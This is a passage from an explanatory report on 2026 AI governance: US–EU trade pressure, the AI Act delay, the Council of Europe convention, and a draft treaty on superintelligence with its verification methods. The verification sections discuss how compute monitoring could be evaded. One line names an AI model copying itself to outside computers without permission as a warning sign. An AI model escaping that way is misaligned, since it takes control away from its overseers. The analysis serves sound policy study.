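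*Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that on 24 July Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU. The investigation would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. It is unclear whether the US Trade Representative has formally opened it.

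In October Politico reported a more specific demand, in a passage that the digital-rights campaigner Penfrat (2026) quoted. Two anonymous sources said the Trump administration had repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission declined to comment. The report is more believable because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly proposed a similar exchange in Brussels in November 2025.

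The latest American measure has a different stated purpose. On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, after finding that they had too much manufacturing capacity (USTR (2026)). The proposed rate for the EU is 15 per cent, the ceiling agreed in 2025, so the measure may simply restore the earlier tariff on a new legal basis. *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒，欧盟高官驳斥“荒谬”，亚洲贸易伙伴纷纷反驳回击* (冯 (2026)) reports that the hearing is on 25 January 2027 and that Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, accused Trump of using tariffs to extract more concessions.

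Washington has tied tariffs to European regulation more openly than to AI safety in its talks with China. But these tariff threats concerned competition rules, online platforms and taxes, not the AI Act.

### The delay to the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties in a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to existing laws. The Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU published the amendments on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

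| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring, education or border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans, including one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | No earlier rule | 2 December 2026 |

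*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for high-risk AI. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists the dates that fall in December 2026. The omnibus left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

### Whether American pressure caused the delay

The Commission changed its position while American pressure was growing. In early July 2025 its spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. In late August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American companies, and less than three months later the Commission proposed the delay. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times cited a senior EU official who said the Commission had been discussing adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration. This account comes from one anonymous official and doesn't show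 that the Commission made concessions, but it is better evidence of American influence than the timing alone.

The evidence that the postponement had domestic causes is stronger. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but companies need technical standards to know which tests would prove it. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* both attribute the postponement to the need for standards and other support.

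The Commission's original proposal fits this explanation. It would have started the high-risk duties before December 2027 if the standards were ready sooner. The Commission would have had little reason to include this condition if it had only wanted to satisfy Washington. The Parliament and the member states later replaced the condition with fixed dates.

European companies also wanted a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Mistral AI also signed, and five months later USTR threatened the company with retaliation for European rules it had wanted to postpone. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's weak growth had influenced the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

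The EU also did things that Washington disliked. It kept the obligations on general-purpose models, which fall heavily on American developers, and it fined Google the day before it published the omnibus. If the Commission had meant the delay to appease Washington, it would probably have postponed the fine too.

The official explanation may be self-serving, since the Commission would not want to admit that it had changed a law under threat. American pressure probably helped the officials who already favoured delaying the rules. But late standards and European lobbying are enough to explain the delay, and no published text shows the United States offering anything in return. The new dates give Washington another year to seek further changes before the high-risk duties begin.

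### The Council of Europe's convention

The United States and the EU have also negotiated a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Data Phoenix lists the United States, Canada and Japan among the observer states that helped draft it. China is not on the list, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022.

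The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, keep records on systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and give the people affected a way to complain. Where appropriate, they must also ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. The parties report to one another on what they have done, but no court can fine them for failing to comply. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

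The main dispute was over the treatment of private companies. According to press reports from early 2024, the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a party chose otherwise, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies as well. Under the compromise in Article 3, the full rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and can change it at any time.

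If a welfare office uses AI to stop someone's benefits, the treaty's full rules apply in every country that has joined, even if a contractor runs the software. If a bank uses the same software to refuse a loan, the full rules apply only where the government has chosen to extend them to companies. Other member governments must still address the risk, but perhaps only through voluntary guidelines. The United States could therefore join without passing anything like the AI Act. The EU planned to use the AI Act to carry out the treaty, so postponing the Act's high-risk rules also postpones some of the protection against companies that the EU intended to give people.

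The United States, Britain, Norway, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to Irish Tech News. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports that 16 countries and the EU signed it in its first year. The Dutch government's record on Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania have signed since then.

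A country that signs the convention must also ratify it to become a party. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but in June the Dutch record still had no date for its entry into force. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The United States signed under President Biden, but a president would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, has little reason to seek that support.

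## Draft agreements to limit AI development and the means of checking them

The Council of Europe's convention obliges governments to protect people from harmful uses of AI, but no text that states have negotiated limits how capable a model may become. Such limits exist only in researchers' proposals. The most detailed is the 15-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the current AI race carries a serious risk of human extinction, but concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

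### The draft treaty, article by article

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", a narrower meaning than the Trump administration's, which uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore have to measure the size of a training run rather than guess its purpose.

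Article III of the draft treaty gives control to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A technical body does the daily work. Its head can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Under Article XIV the council can also amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, so a country like India or France would be accepting in advance whatever Washington and Beijing later agreed. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but could hardly sign alongside China, so the commentary suggests a separate inspection arrangement, like the one that already covers its nuclear facilities.

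Article IV sets limits on training, counted in operations. The number 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval by inspectors and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

For runs in the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site, and either could stop the run, even in the other's country. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ban's limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily.

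Articles V to VII deal with chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared site within 120 days. The owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Governments update a register of these groups every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors track new chips from the factory, and members do not normally sell any to outsiders. At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras and power meters check that the chips are running permitted models and not training new ones. If nobody can verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since the drafters' own timetable allows two years to find the smallest groups.

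Limits on hardware would fail if better methods let a small training run achieve what once took a large one. Article VIII therefore bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. To check compliance, Article IX lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite as a precedent the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But governments can also restrict nuclear weapons by guarding the uranium and plutonium they require, whereas AI researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

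Article X lets members use satellites and other intelligence to check on each other, and offers asylum to whistleblowers. A member can also ask for a challenge inspection, in which a team visits a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country must accept up to 20 a year. But approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The drafters modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

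Under Article XI, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then call for sanctions or require the government to give up hardware. If credible evidence shows that someone is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The target may be a member or a non-member. The attacker must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

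Under Article XIII, the technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the thresholds need to change. The treaty has no end date, but Article XV lets a member leave with 12 months' notice if it first removes or disables its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces. Russia later suspended its part in START's successor, New START, and accused the United States of violations. Neither treaty required a departing state to disarm. A government leaving the AI treaty to build larger models would have little reason to surrender its chips first, unless it expected an attack.

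### What a compute threshold means in practice

The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit the number of computing operations instead, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run.

An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it might achieve 40 per cent of that speed, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. At that rate, one chip would need about 29,000 days, or 79 years, to do 10²⁴ operations. About 29,000 chips sharing the work could do it in one day.

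| Chips | Time to 10²² (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues' estimates are about 40 per cent as long, because they assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of their maximum speed and use less precise numbers, which they can process faster. By their figures, 16 chips would take two years to reach the banned level. On either set of assumptions, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could not easily break the ban.

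An operator with 10,000 chips could cross the limit in less than the five days allowed for answering a complaint. This would not necessarily be disastrous, because the drafters set the limit well below the level they thought dangerous in 2025. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, would take the same chips more than nine months.

Improving training efficiency is a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. The drafters cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 chips could train it in 22 days. A training run at the legal limit would then produce a model that needs 81 times as much computation today.

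To hold AI ability constant, the council would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. It would also have to cut the number of chips that people may own without monitoring from 16 to about five after one year and to less than one after three, when the rule would cover ordinary gaming computers. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but a single discovery could still make the thresholds too loose. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

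The thresholds also limit training but not the use of finished models. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models could do little to advance AI research. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading developers, so a treaty signed today would need to supervise how companies use them too. Scher and colleagues expected such checks to be more intrusive, and perhaps impossible if models improved enough.

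### How inspectors could check compliance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips did the work their operator reported, that this work followed the rules, that the chips did no unreported work, and that nobody is hiding undeclared chips. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst.

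| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Chips that have gone missing | Who owns how many chips, and where | Partly; old and smuggled chips are hard to trace |
| On-site inspections | False chip counts, chips moved in or out | The layout and equipment of a site | Yes, if the host admits inspectors |
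| Security features inside chips | What a chip computed, and roughly where it is | Very little, unless someone hacks them | Not reliably against a determined state |
| Devices attached to chips | Data traffic or power use that does not fit the reported work | Patterns of use, or model data if the device is badly designed | No; engineers still have to develop and test them |
| Satellite and energy data | Large undeclared data centres | Little that satellites cannot already see | Yes, for the largest sites |
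| National intelligence | Secret projects, including those of non-members | Possibly secrets unrelated to AI | Yes, but with unknown reliability |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | False records, secret orders, banned research | Anything the staff know, unless rules limit the questions | Yes, but with unknown reliability |

New chips are the easiest to register, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Existing chips are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues thought that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

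*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. These measures would show where the chips are but not what they compute. A fairly simple remedy is to limit the connections between chips, because they exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate freely and allow only slow connections between the groups. The site could still serve customers but could not efficiently do a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read any code. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this check.

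Security features inside a chip could keep a signed record of its work. The chip could also show its rough location by answering signals from servers in known places, since a reply takes longer from farther away. But a capable state might forge the record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in security technology made by Intel and a competitor. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

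Separate devices avoid some of this cost because technicians can add them to existing chips. A tap on the network cables could sample the data passing between chips, while a power meter could show whether the chips were working harder than reported. Inspectors could repeat random segments of a reported training run on computers that both sides trust to see whether they get the same result. To protect the model, the host would control everything leaving the room and might let out only "pass" or "fail".

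Each government would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two guard processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. They calculate that inspecting one device in every thousand at the factory would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but a chance of less than 10 per cent if only 100 were compromised. Even one compromised device may be enough for a thief to copy a powerful model out of a protected site.

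Satellites and energy data work best for finding large sites. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, enough to require large substations and power lines. A thousand chips need less than one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary factory. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide chips under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build such sites, so using one of these companies might expose the project to informers.

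The same reasoning supports interviews and whistleblower programmes. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and a government would struggle to keep that many people quiet. A cheating government would be safer with a smaller, carefully chosen team, and AI agents that do the engineering will leave fewer human witnesses. Banned research is especially hard to detect because it needs few people and little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to detect it but acknowledges that such work could also guide evaders.

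Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. The technical studies are more cautious. Scher and Thiergart expected most methods to need years of research, though they thought giving inspectors enough access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand chips running for 90 days would do about nine times as much computation as the draft treaty allows, so a government could break the limit with a project too small for these methods to catch reliably.

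### The arithmetic of deterrence

Cheating is unattractive when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If inspectors catch 30 per cent of breaches, the penalty must be more than 3.3 times the gain. More checks reduce the penalty needed. If six independent checks each catch 30 per cent of breaches, only about 12 per cent (0.7⁶) escape all six. The checks together catch the other 88 per cent, so the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain.

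The combined detection rate is much lower if the checks share a weakness. Suppose all six cover only declared sites, and half of all breaches happen elsewhere. A check that catches 30 per cent of all breaches must then catch 60 per cent of those at declared sites. Together the six catch almost every breach at those sites, but only about half of all breaches. A government that knows about the gap will move its whole project to a hidden site, where these checks cannot find it.

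Several verification methods share weaknesses. Cameras, power meters and chip security features cannot reveal an undeclared site that uses older chips. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can both fail when the team is small and loyal. Combining different kinds of methods therefore helps more than adding another meter to a building that inspectors already visit.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the six wrongly reports a breach in 2 per cent of years, a country that obeys every rule will face an accusation about once every nine years. Baker and colleagues propose responding to doubtful evidence in steps, first with a request for clarification, then with closer inspection or a temporary shutdown.

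Detection must also come early enough for others to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to react. In one example, cooperation holds only until month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and is a good argument for limiting chip production as well as training. The draft's Article VI allows the council to do this but does not require it.

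The penalty in these calculations is the one that other governments would actually impose. Sanctions on a small state can be severe, but the United States and China would find it much harder to punish each other because each has nuclear weapons and a large share of world trade.

### Milder proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular technical exchanges instead of a treaty. Specialists would compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether model errors could damage critical infrastructure. They would also compare methods of red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. MacCarthy and Schonander base their proposal on the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, because neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. Negotiators had to settle only when and how to announce it.

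Shared testing methods would make later rules easier to write. If American testers ask a model written questions about viruses while Chinese testers measure whether it helps a beginner in a laboratory, the same model may pass one test and fail the other. Governments can test models without taking copies of them. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

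Scher and colleagues describe a series of smaller steps that could lead to their treaty. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Later they would notify each other before major training runs and releases. Once a year, each would confidentially report the purpose and abilities of its most consequential systems, and the location and capacity of its data centres, without sharing the models themselves.

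Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices of missile launches since 1988. A notice about a training run could likewise prevent alarm if the other side spotted a sudden concentration of chips. At the speeds in the worked example, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips takes about a month, so a notice on the first day would leave some time for questions. But a training run in an existing data centre looks much like ordinary business from outside, while satellites can detect a missile launch. A notice might also prompt a rival to start a larger run of its own.

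Joint rules against misuse by terrorists and criminals would serve the interests of both the US and Chinese governments, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the purpose of his "protocol" in May 2026. Such a rule might require developers to test whether a model helps a beginner make a dangerous virus, and to withhold the downloadable version if it does. The rule would matter most for open models, because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A breach would be easy to detect, because anyone can check whether a model is online. Scher and colleagues list shared US-China standards for open models among the steps governments could take now. MacCarthy and Schonander favour joint work on making open models safer, but warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attack on its industry.

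*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, the two governments might agree to halt work on any model that copies itself to outside computers without permission. Neither would have to stop until the warning sign appeared, so the pact would be easier to join than a general cap. But each would still need to know that the other had reported the warning sign and stopped work.

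### Objections and replies

Inspections could expose military secrets and let a rival steal the models they are supposed to control. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, and allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Defenders of inspections can also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Sharing a list of data centres is less dangerous than that. Giving access to the chips is riskier than sharing a list, because a thief could use a stolen model immediately. Until engineers have tested the protective technology against skilled attackers, both governments have good reason to keep foreign devices away from their best models.

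Another objection is that limits on large sites would push cheats towards small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. Whistleblowers and records of chip sales could still expose such a network, since neither depends on the size of a site. But there is no guarantee that these methods would keep working for decades. Baker and colleagues think no regime can hold back a given ability indefinitely while chips and AI methods improve. They see verification as a way to gain time to build defences, whereas the draft treaty's research ban is meant to make a much longer halt possible.

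American critics would add that a cap gives away the country's lead. Scher and colleagues concede this but reply that the lead is short. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States paused alone. Gan's model is somewhat reassuring about a joint pause. In it, a follower learns partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes, so a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Scher and Thiergart also mention that the United States might not need an agreement in the short term if export controls and very strong security around its models preserved its lead.

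China would also complain of lost advantage. Because of American export controls, Beijing has invested heavily in catching up with Taiwan's chip factories. The draft would freeze that effort by banning research into better AI chips and requiring American consent for transfers of the machines that make them. A version acceptable to China would probably need to guarantee it a supply of chips for permitted uses.

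The power to enforce the treaty is also open to abuse. A government could bomb a competitor's data centre and claim that the attack was protective. The draft requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate, forbids territorial conquest and has the council review each action. But the council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. States outside the treaty would not have agreed to accept an attack and could treat it as an act of war. The article is frightening for members too, because it allows two nuclear powers to strike each other's territory on "credible evidence".

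Governments could use the tracking of researchers and chips to watch their domestic critics. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race might give one to ten people control of superintelligence, which they consider a far greater threat to freedom. A reader who accepts that comparison could still want courts and legislatures to supervise the new powers, and the treaty text leaves such safeguards to each country.

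### Where governments stood in 2026

The idea of slowing AI development reached senior politicians in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on the subject. Experts assessed those commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its companion piece, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming summit. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on training.

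The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so it is very unlikely to accept the draft treaty. China has been more willing to discuss common rules, but its published proposals do not include caps on its companies' training runs or inspections by Americans. Neither government has publicly promised to tell the other before a large training run begins.
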